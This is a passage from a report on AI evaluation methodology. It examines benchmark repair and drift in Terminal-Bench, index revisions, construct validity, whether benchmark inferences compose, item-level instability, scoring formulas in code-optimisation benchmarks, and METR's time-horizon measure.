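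Two other checks are more informative. Auditors built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly gave the same main label. Their agreement score was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two auditors can still share a mistake. Cheaper models agreed fairly well on which tasks to flag but poorly on which had drifted, so the researchers rely on rerunning the reference solution to detect drift.

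The better test came from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, whose developers reviewed 34 randomly chosen tasks by hand, including tasks that the procedure had passed. The procedure had flagged 14, and the developers confirmed 12. They also found defects that it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Spotting such errors takes knowledge of the subject, which suggests that the procedure works better on broken software than on mistaken content.

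### What the repairs changed

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The fitted line through the results was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

so an agent with 50 percent on the old version would get about 54 on the new one. Individual agents departed from this line. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness gained 12.1 points, Terminal-Bench (2026) reports, and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that would have failed it anyway.

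Much of the change came from five tasks. The average pass rate on each rose from 15 percent or less to above 50 percent after the repair. In one, the agent had to write a single file that runs as both C and Python, and the pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent. Agents had often solved these tasks before the repair, but the tests had rejected their solutions.

The order of the agents changed little. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.958. The 19 agents typically moved one or two places, and none moved more than three. Buchanan and colleagues borrowed this check from Recht and colleagues' work on ImageNet, but it is a weaker test here because Recht and colleagues replaced every image, whereas 61 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks stayed the same. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the shared tasks. The agents also used models ranging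 from small open ones to the strongest commercial ones, and a few repairs are unlikely to reverse differences that large. A buyer choosing between closely ranked agents near the top could still pick a different one depending on the version of the benchmark.

Time limits affected some comparisons more than the repairs did. At the standard limits, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. The researchers gave some agents up to 32 times as long. GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. So Codex had mainly made the models faster rather than more capable. Speed matters to a user waiting for an answer, but the original gap would have misled someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

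### Filtering, refreshing and replacing

Maintainers can delete doubtful items instead of repairing them. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, though it later reported that tests in that subset also rejected correct solutions. Filtering is simple and avoids arguments about how to rewrite a task, but it reduces what the benchmark covers. Deleting the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench would have left 61 and, with one attempt per task, raised the standard error of a 60 percent score from 5.2 to 6.3 points. It would also have removed 19 hard tasks, which are the most likely to distinguish between strong agents.

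Another way to deal with drift is to freeze the whole environment by storing copies of every package and web page. This makes old results reproducible, but the copies go out of date, and an agent that does well with a stored website may struggle with the current one.

Some developers refresh their benchmarks instead. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the broader LiveBench both receive new questions regularly, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend such updates. However, the developers have to keep finding good questions, and a later batch may be easier or harder than an earlier one. Adding new questions also doesn't fix old ones that have broken.

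Replacement is the most thorough option and probably the most expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model why. They write the usefulness of an item for comparing leading models as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches ability, because an item that every model solves, or that every model fails, separates nobody. As c rises, old items lose value and new ones have to be harder. Few people can write such items, so Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the one before. Rising replacement costs follow directly from that assumption. They also show that a private producer will invest too little, because a good benchmark benefits many people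 who never pay for it.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 needed replacing within months. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4 percent on it, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, which now marks the benchmark as archived. Every task had been passed by at least one agent. If anything, the repairs brought saturation closer, because they let agents get credit for tasks that had been nearly impossible to pass. This limits the claim that repairs extend a benchmark's life. They can keep the grading correct while a benchmark is in use and make a high final score more believable, but they cannot stop models from saturating it.

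### Comparisons over time

Revisions cause more trouble when a publisher combines many benchmarks into one index, because whole tests change as well as the items in them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its Intelligence Index at least six times in 2026. It added Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September. Even an August update that Artificial Analysis (2026) called minor, which mainly changed the grading models, raised scores slightly.

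The largest revision came on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5. It added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three, which left nine. For the first time, tests with private items or hidden answers made up most of the index, at 60 percent. Claude Opus 5 had led in August with 63 points, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58. The top score fell because the tests had become harder, so a chart joining the two figures would wrongly suggest that the best available model had got worse.

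A gap between models can change in the same way. In version 4.3 of the index, the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, trailed the overall leader by 3 points. In version 5, the gap was 12. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still awaiting release, scored 31 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a shortened and corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 points below it on a new test of scientific work. Those two tests make up 10 and 15 percent of the index, so they account for about 7 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index, Kimi had the highest score of any model. The jump from 3 to 12 is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers had fallen further behind in those seven weeks. The larger gap may still be more accurate if the new tests are better.

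Publishers can keep old and new results comparable in several ways, such as fixing the conversion from a test's scores to index points. Artificial Analysis does this for a test of office work that compares models head-to-head and ranks them by Elo rating, the system used in chess. Because these ratings can shift when new models are added, the company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index and converts it with a fixed formula, (rating − 500) / 2000. This protects the index against changes in which models are compared, but not against the removal of the test.

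In its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI adjusts old scores to account for known benchmark errors. It rescales results from the first version of FrontierMath because 43 percent of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors. It divides each old score by 0.57, the share of problems without errors, so a score of 40 percent becomes about 70 percent. The correction assumes that models scored zero on the faulty problems. Because it raises every score by the same proportion, it can't recover differences between models that the errors concealed. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the newer one.

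*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more general method, used in Epoch AI's index, that estimates model ability and test difficulty together. If the same models score 80 percent on an old test and 50 percent on a new one, the method can estimate how much harder the new test is, and then place a model that took only the old test on the same scale. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index of this kind together with version 5, so readers can now use one index to choose among current models and another to follow progress. Linking tests this way requires that they have enough models in common and measure roughly the same ability. A single difference in difficulty can't connect an old test of algebra to a new test of office work.

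Stable rankings don't guarantee stable trends either. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Removing the benchmarks Zhu had flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the estimated yearly fall by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original figure. The price index depends on the distances between models, which changed even though their order barely did.

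### Whether a repaired test is still the same test

The main objection to repair is that the new version measures something different. If a developer reports 60 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a rival reports 64 percent on 2.1, the rival's model may be no better. Maintainers could also favour certain models, even unintentionally, through their choice of what to fix. The 12-point gain for one agent shows how much such choices could change a score.

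Two teams repaired the same benchmark in different but defensible ways, so their versions are not interchangeable. When a task's instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai usually added the missing requirement to the instructions. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often relaxed the tests to accept any correct solution, because spelling out what the grader expects can give away part of the answer. Z.ai also adapted the tasks to one harness, and in five of them told the agent that it could not view images. Version 2.1 contains no such changes, so every agent gets the same task. Z.ai's changes to the environment alone had raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 percent.

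Buchanan and colleagues reply that maintainers should number each version, publish every change, and rerun the same agents on both versions to see whether the ranking holds. They do not claim that the old and new scores are equivalent. If a repair makes a task easier or harder, maintainers should record that rather than adjust the task to restore the old pass rate. Matching the old rate would make the two versions look comparable by preserving the effect of the defect.

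Their finding on drift answers the objection better. Twelve of the 89 tasks had broken since release because something outside them had changed, even though nobody had edited the benchmark. Agents that took Terminal-Bench 2.0 on release day and six months later might therefore have faced different tests under the same name. When tasks depend on the outside world, leaving a benchmark alone doesn't keep its scores comparable. The objection is stronger for a fixed set of written questions with permanent answers, because only corrections change the test.

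Even when a benchmark's versions are numbered, someone has to run earlier models again to get their scores on the new version. This costs money and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. A withdrawn model's old score can be compared directly only with other scores on the same version and, if the tasks drift over time, only with scores from about the same time.

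## The view that a score supports only narrow claims

Suppose a benchmark has no faulty items, grading errors or leaked answers. A model that scores 80 percent has then really solved 80 percent of the items. But people usually go on to conclude that the model can reason, or understands language, or could do a lawyer's research. Some critics think benchmarks go wrong mainly in this step from score to ability, and that better items alone can't fix it.

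### A museum of everything

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can stand for vision or language as a whole, because any dataset is finite, comes from particular places and reflects somebody's choices. They compare benchmarks of "general" ability to the museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book, from which they took their paper's title. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but when the Muppet Grover has seen every room, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

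One of their examples is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of tests. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. They chose two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. Another example is ImageNet. One of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45 percent of its images came from the United States and only about 1 percent each from China and India.

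Averaging over such collections is a further problem because the same accuracy can mean different things on different tasks, a point Raji and colleagues take from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80 percent might be good enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom needs 99 percent or more.

Raji and colleagues argue that adding more countries and more tasks would not solve the problem, because the collection would never be complete. An incomplete sample can still support broad claims if it is drawn well. Pollsters can describe millions of voters from a thousand interviews because they know roughly who the voters are and can try to draw from them at random. But nobody has a list of every task that involves language. The argument is therefore strong against claims of general ability, and much weaker against a benchmark for a job that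 someone can define, such as reading the handwritten postcodes on a country's mail. Raji and colleagues accept this. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and they want designers to return to concrete, well-scoped tasks.

### What 445 benchmarks report

Four years later, Bean and colleagues checked how benchmark designers support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out most of the unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each paper they kept.

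| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The paper compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
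| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |

The first two rows together imply that about 59 percent of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Without statistical tests, readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, separate it from other skills, choose items that represent the task, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the link between the test and the claim. Separating skills matters on GSM8K, for example, because a model can reason correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake. To test the reasoning alone, a grader could accept an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 as the answer and calculate the result itself.

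These counts describe what papers report. A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its designers never argued that it does, so missing evidence is a reason for less confidence in a test, not proof that the test fails. The experts' agreement when two of them reviewed the same paper also averaged only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the review to support its conclusion that missing validity, or missing evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, despite likely contamination, and ask for more clarity where people extend the result to logical reasoning.

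### Whether the labels name different abilities

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After dropping eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to answer format, they found that a benchmark labeled reasoning and one labeled knowledge often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks with the same label did.

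Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Some labels look wrong. BBQ is labeled a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

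The overlap between reasoning and knowledge scores is harder to interpret because one general ability might drive both, and Desai and colleagues did not isolate its effect. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people, whose scores on different mental tests also tend to rise and fall together, but they still distinguish reasoning from memory.

They can do so because they have a theory of how the two are related. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers need one too. A nomological network is a map of how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities, and researchers can test each predicted relation. They would begin with narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and talk about "reasoning" only once results on many such tasks matched the predictions. Without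 this work, it is misleading to say that a model reasons well, because people will expect everything that usually comes with good reasoning in a person. Freiesleben suggests starting from the best-supported theory of human abilities, but accepts that the map for language models may turn out different.

### From "scores 80 percent" to "can do the job"

A buyer may not care what reasoning is and only want to know whether the model can do some job. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out what has to be true for a score to show that. It writes the inference as

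M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. Applied to a model that scores 80 percent on a test of legal research, the assumptions build up as follows.

| Conclusion | Assumptions it adds | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| The model would score about 80% on more questions of the same kind | The model is independent of the test data; the questions are independent draws from one source; there are enough of them | Internal |
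| It would score about 80% on other tests of legal research | Performance holds when the data, the form of the problem or the scoring rule changes | External |
| It is about 80% accurate at legal research | The tests describe the task, represent all its parts, and score good work as good | Content |
| It is that useful in the job | The scoring rule reflects what right and wrong answers are worth there, and the test meets the job's requirements | Consequential |

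Ordinary statistics covers only the top row. The rebuilt test showed that ImageNet accuracy already fails at external validity, although *The Benchmarking Epistemology* agrees with Hardt that the rankings have much better support.

WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, does well on content but falls short on usefulness. GraphCast, a machine-learning model, beat a leading physics-based system on several of the benchmark's measures. But a company that plans the supply of solar power risks a blackout if it expects too much sunshine, and only a temporary surplus if it expects too little. The standard scores don't reflect that difference, and GraphCast doesn't supply the estimates of uncertainty that such planning depends on. Users can close part of this gap by defining their own scores on WeatherBench, but only if they know what the planning requires.

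Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that used years of family surveys to predict how 15-year-olds were doing. The best prediction of school grades scored 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. That score alone does not show that lives are unpredictable, because the surveys missed some of what affects grades. When researchers interviewed some of the families, they found, for example, a girl whose grades were better than predicted because she had strong support outside her immediate family, which the survey had not covered.

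### Why two sound inferences may not combine

Evidence for the different steps usually comes from different studies. For example, a developer tests the model, a software company builds a product around it, and a law firm checks how well its lawyers catch mistakes. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines what happens when someone combines the results.

Reynolds starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which equally fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, a high score on legal questions fits "good at legal reasoning", "good at legal questions that come with the relevant texts" and "good at questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit every test item, but they have different implications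 for a request that requires a search for current cases. A thousand more questions of the same kind might not distinguish them. Reynolds calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases projectible if the evidence warrants it. The term applies only to a particular inference from a benchmark, not to the benchmark itself.

Even two projectible inferences may not form a chain:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

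Even when there is enough evidence for each of two inferences, there may not be enough to draw one after the other, because neither study may have tested a step that the combined conclusion depends on. Suppose that a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and that lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in a product's drafts. Multiplying these figures doesn't show that about 89 percent of the final memos will be sound. If the product's search misses a decisive case on 20 percent of requests, and the lawyers don't run their own search, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both findings are true. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers' study counted only invented citations.

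Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

The chain can also break when the studies do meet. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. Then

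P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states d of the draft. A study of reviewers usually gives P(Z | D), which ignores the benchmark score. Suppose that two systems handle the same requests, and the one with the lower score produces 80 defective drafts and the other 20. Reviewers catch 78 of the 80, which are mostly invented citations, but only 12 of the 20, which are mostly missing cases. Overall they catch 90 percent. Applying that average to the higher-scoring system predicts two defective memos, when there are really eight. The lower-scoring system leaves only two, so the choice based on the benchmark and the average is the wrong one.

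To find such gaps, Reynolds proposes writing down five things about each of the two studies being joined: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A mismatch in any of them requires further evidence. Even when all five match, someone who knows the subject still has to check whether an average hides a difference like the one between the two systems.

A firm can also skip the chain and test the model on the firm's own work. Reynolds illustrates this with invented results for a legal assistant. The firm will accept defects in at most 3 percent of reviewed memos. On 200 requests about termination clauses, one defective memo remains after review, and the upper confidence bound is 2.35 percent, so the firm can use the assistant for these requests. On 200 requests about notice periods, 18 defective memos remain after review, which is too many. These results don't show whether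 the model is good at legal reasoning, but the firm can make both decisions without knowing that.

### Movement that an average hides

A benchmark report can also break the chain by leaving out what the next study needs. Suppose a new version of a model takes the same 100 items as the old one, and let δᵢ be the change in its score on item i. Reynolds separates the improvements from the losses, each averaged over all N items:

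F⁺ = (1/N) Σ max(δᵢ, 0)

F⁻ = (1/N) Σ max(−δᵢ, 0)

The net change is L = F⁺ − F⁻, and the item instability is INS = F⁺ + F⁻. If, on a 100-item test, the new version solves 10 items that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one solved, then F⁺ is 0.10 and F⁻ is 0.08. The net change is 0.02, which a developer would announce as a two-point gain, but the instability is 0.18 because 18 items changed. A version that solved two more items and lost none would have the same net change and an instability of only 0.02. The total score doesn't distinguish these two upgrades, though the difference matters to a customer whose work resembles the eight lost items.

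Some of this movement may be chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Testers therefore need to repeat the test before they can say that an upgrade broke something.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured instability by running each question 20 times with about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words before it and 20 times without them. They tested eight models on four benchmarks. Reynolds reports that, across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median size of the net change was 0.0068 and the median item instability was 0.0678. In a typical combination, the total score moved by less than one point, while the scores on individual items moved by almost seven points on average.

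The larger figure seems to include some chance variation. After Zhang and colleagues subtract an estimate of that variation, the median instability is about four points, still roughly six times the median net change. The 32 combinations share models and questions, so they aren't 32 independent confirmations. The experiment compared each model with itself, so it provides no direct evidence about upgrades.

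The losses were concentrated in a small share of the questions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points overall but 53 points on the worst-affected tenth. Among models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 was the most stable, with an instability of at most 4.9 points on any benchmark. Users would have trouble avoiding the affected questions, because those that the added text made harder for one model were no more likely than other questions to become harder for another model.

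Low instability doesn't make a model safe either, because items that the model fails both before and after a change add nothing to L or INS, however serious those failures are.

### What a narrow test can still do

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that all measurement is partial. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers only a few local roads, but its result is still useful. Similarly, a company can use a benchmark to choose between two models without establishing that either can reason. If the benchmark ranks 70 percent of pairs of models in the same order as the company's own work does, picking the higher scorer is better than choosing at random.

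The overlap that Desai and colleagues found supports this reply. If tests with different labels rank models alike, a result on one is informative about the others. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models and 12 tests in which Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in the scores. Such a factor may not last, though. Reynolds also cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent once models that reason at length had arrived. Even when benchmarks agree with each other, studies of models in use are needed to show whether the scores predict performance at work.

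High scores may also be some evidence of reliability. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) link strong performance on a task to consistent answers when the prompt is reworded, and they consider models ready for real use on older, easier tasks. That would address one common worry about scores, though rewording a question is a much smaller change than giving the model a new job.

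More sweeping scepticism is harder to defend. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, called benchmark performance "highly unsuitable" as a measure of general competence, and questioned whether correct numerical answers on FrontierMath would show mathematical insight or only elaborate guessing. Much of Fodor's evidence came from GPT-4 and other models that developers have long since replaced. Someone who needs correct answers to new problems of the same kind can also use a model that reliably supplies them, whether or not it has mathematical insight. Fodor's doubt about insight matters when that person wants to use the model for a different kind of problem.

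Reynolds accepts most of the case for narrow tests. A benchmark can help a firm decide which systems to try, and separate findings can support a broader claim if someone tests how they connect. Not every purchase needs 400 test cases. A firm with less money can check some closed files, run the assistant alongside ordinary work for a while, and approve it for fewer uses. But the 70 percent figure in the company's reasoning would need evidence, which means trying several models on both the benchmark and the company's work. A trial of one model can't provide that evidence, because the model's benchmark score is the same for every request.

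## How a few unusual items can decide a score

A model's score on a 500-item benchmark can depend mostly on ten of the items. The cause may be the formula that combines the results, or a shortage of items that the best models get right about half the time. Weighting every item equally does not always help, because some items represent far more real-world use than others.

### One failure among 498 tasks

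SWE-fficiency tests whether coding agents can make existing programs run faster. It has 498 tasks from nine open-source projects. In each, an expert has already sped up the code, and the expert's version serves as the reference solution. The benchmark compares the two with a speedup ratio:

SR = agent's speedup / expert's speedup

A ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the expert, and 0.5 means that its version takes twice as long to run. The leaderboard combines the ratios with a harmonic mean, after raising any ratio below 0.001 to that floor:

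score = N / Σ 1/max(SRᵢ, 0.001)

If an agent matches the expert on every task, each term in the sum is 1 and the score is 498/498 = 1. If it instead breaks one program that the expert made 1,000 times faster, the benchmark treats the failed change as no change, so the ratio for that task is 0.001 and its term in the sum is 1,000. The score falls to 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33, whereas an ordinary average of the ratios would fall only to 0.998. A second failure of the same kind would lower the score to about 0.20.

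The agent can't make up for this failure on other tasks. Being twice as fast as the expert on a task adds 0.5 to the sum instead of 1, and being ten times as fast adds 0.1. No success can therefore lower the sum by a whole unit, while the failure raises it by 999. Even if the other 497 programs ran instantly, the score would be just under 0.5. An agent exactly half as fast as the expert on every task would score 0.5 and rank higher.

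The formula has a sensible rationale. Both speedups are relative to the same original program, so 1/SR is the running time of the agent's version divided by that of the expert's. Suppose each of the 498 programs takes one second with the expert's code, and someone runs them all in a row. The expert's versions take 498 seconds, and the agent's take 1,497, including the one it failed to speed up. A score of 0.33 correctly reflects that the whole job takes about three times as long with the agent's code.

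In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each task contributed to the scores of eight agents on the public leaderboard, which all used the same harness with different models. With equal weights, ten tasks would carry 2 percent of the total, but each agent's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 percent. The single worst task carried between 6.3 and 33.6 percent. The 33.6 percent figure was for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a ratio of 0.00134 on that task. It led the eight with a score of 0.225, and would have scored about 0.34 if it had matched the expert on that task.

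Chen and colleagues raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5 to test how much the ranking depended on the size of the penalty. The largest penalty for a failure was then one unit, about the same as the largest gain from a success. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs swapped order. The table lists the five models that took the top places under one rule or the other, with ranks in brackets.

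| Model | Official score | Score with capped penalty | Median ratio | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1st) | 0.904 (3rd) | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2nd) | 0.867 (5th) | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3rd) | 0.952 (1st) | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4th) | 0.944 (2nd) | 1.004 | 259 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 (7th) | 0.888 (4th) | 0.993 | 235 |

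Claude Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 46 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 did and had a higher median, yet its official score was almost a third lower. The capped version isn't the true ranking either, because its floor of 0.5 gives the same score to a program that takes twice as long as the expert's and one that takes a thousand times as long. Chen and colleagues don't propose it as the true ranking.

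### A second leaderboard for the same skill

GSO also tests agents on speeding up code, with 102 tasks from ten projects, but its scoring is simpler. A task counts as solved if the agent's version is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. Each task is worth just under one percentage point, so a single failure barely changes the score. However, a version with 99 percent of the expert's speedup gets no credit.

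The official GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards order 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. GPT-5 is second of the eight agents on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, the number of pairs ordered differently fell to six, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.76. Applying the harmonic mean to both benchmarks instead raised the number to 11. The scoring rule therefore seems to explain part of the mismatch. The rest must come from the tasks and from chance, which are hard to separate with only eight agents.

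On ImageNet, changing the scoring rule hardly affected the ranking, probably because each photograph is marked right or wrong, so no mistake can count for more than one image. A running time, by contrast, can be a thousand times too long, and if the scoring formula preserves that ratio, a few extreme cases can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

Some of these tasks are also poor tests, because the expert's own version doesn't reliably run faster. Chen and colleagues reran 740 reference solutions from GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, three times on each of four types of cloud machine. They then checked whether each task still met the rule its designers had used to accept it.

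| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's version faster than the original in all 12 runs | Task met its benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |

This test is strict because one bad run in twelve disqualifies a task, even though the task may still provide some information. The problem with SWE-Perf is more serious. Its median reference solution changed the running time by only 0.03 percent, while the timing of a typical task varied by 1.4 percentage points from run to run, so an agent could match or miss the target by luck. The machines were no noisier on SWE-Perf than on the other two benchmarks, but the noise rarely mattered on those two because the typical expert more than halved the running time.

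Even the dependable tasks include few on which agents as a group fall short of the expert. Chen and colleagues examined ten submissions for the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency that had passed every rerun. At least one submission matched the expert on 384 of them. On 65 of the other 66, some agent wrote a correct version that was faster than the original but slower than the expert's. A company that runs several agents and keeps the best result could therefore show progress by GSO's rule on only those 66 tasks. It would be measuring the step from a good speedup to an expert one, a much narrower skill than making programs faster.

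### Equal weights for unequal use

Counting every task once, as GSO does, stops any one task from dominating the score, but it can give too little weight to the tasks that matter most to users. In Gans's bridge example, described earlier in this report, long spans sag and a walker spends most of the crossing on them. His model also gives a formula for how far a benchmark with equal weights will understate the error that users encounter.

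Gans pictures all possible requests as points along a line. The model has the right answer at some of these points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected error is zero where it has the right answer and greatest halfway between two neighboring points of this kind. Averaged over a gap of length X, the expected squared error is X/6, so tripling the length of the gap triples this average.

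Suppose that a benchmark takes one item from each gap. It will report an average error of E[X]/6, where E[X] is the average length of a gap. Users' requests fall evenly along the line, so a gap three times as long also receives three times as many of them. Weighting each gap by its length gives an average error of E[X²]/(6·E[X]). The ratio of the two is

users' error / benchmark's error = E[X²] / E[X]² = 1 + CV²

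where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. The second step uses the definition of variance, E[X²] − E[X]².

If two regions have lengths 1 and 3, the benchmark's average error is 2, leaving out the common factor of one sixth. Users make a quarter of their requests in the short region and three quarters in the long one, so their average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, or 1.25 times the benchmark's figure. The formula gives the same result. The lengths have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient of variation is 0.5 and the factor is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. In Gans's baseline, the known points fall at random, so the gaps between them have a standard deviation equal to their mean. The coefficient is then 1, and users' average error is twice the benchmark's figure.

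Training that improves the model evenly does not remove this bias. If doubling the number of known points shortens the regions to 0.5 and 1.5, the benchmark's average falls to 1 and the users' average to 1.25, so the users' average is still 1.25 times the benchmark's. If the developer instead works only on the weak region and shifts a known point so that both regions have length 2, the users' average falls from 2.5 to 2. The benchmark's average stays at 2 because it counts each region once, so the score does not reflect the improvement in the region where most users run into trouble.

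The factor of 2 is a result about points scattered on a line, and nobody has measured it for an actual benchmark. It depends on errors growing in proportion to the size of a region. If errors were the same everywhere, equal weights would not distort the score. Testers can avoid relying on the formula by drawing items in proportion to real requests. When they can't, the formula still shows that they need to measure how unequal the regions are and whether the model does worse in the large ones.

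### Few tasks at the top of the range

METR's time horizon, which the report introduced as a possible unit for progress, is sensitive to a few items because long tasks are scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation computes it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task of length t:

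p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. With these values, the chance of success is at least 80 percent only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

METR published the first version of its chart in March 2025. Later that year, the essay *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. One extra success on those tasks raises the success rate for the range by about seven percentage points. The topics of the tasks were public, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

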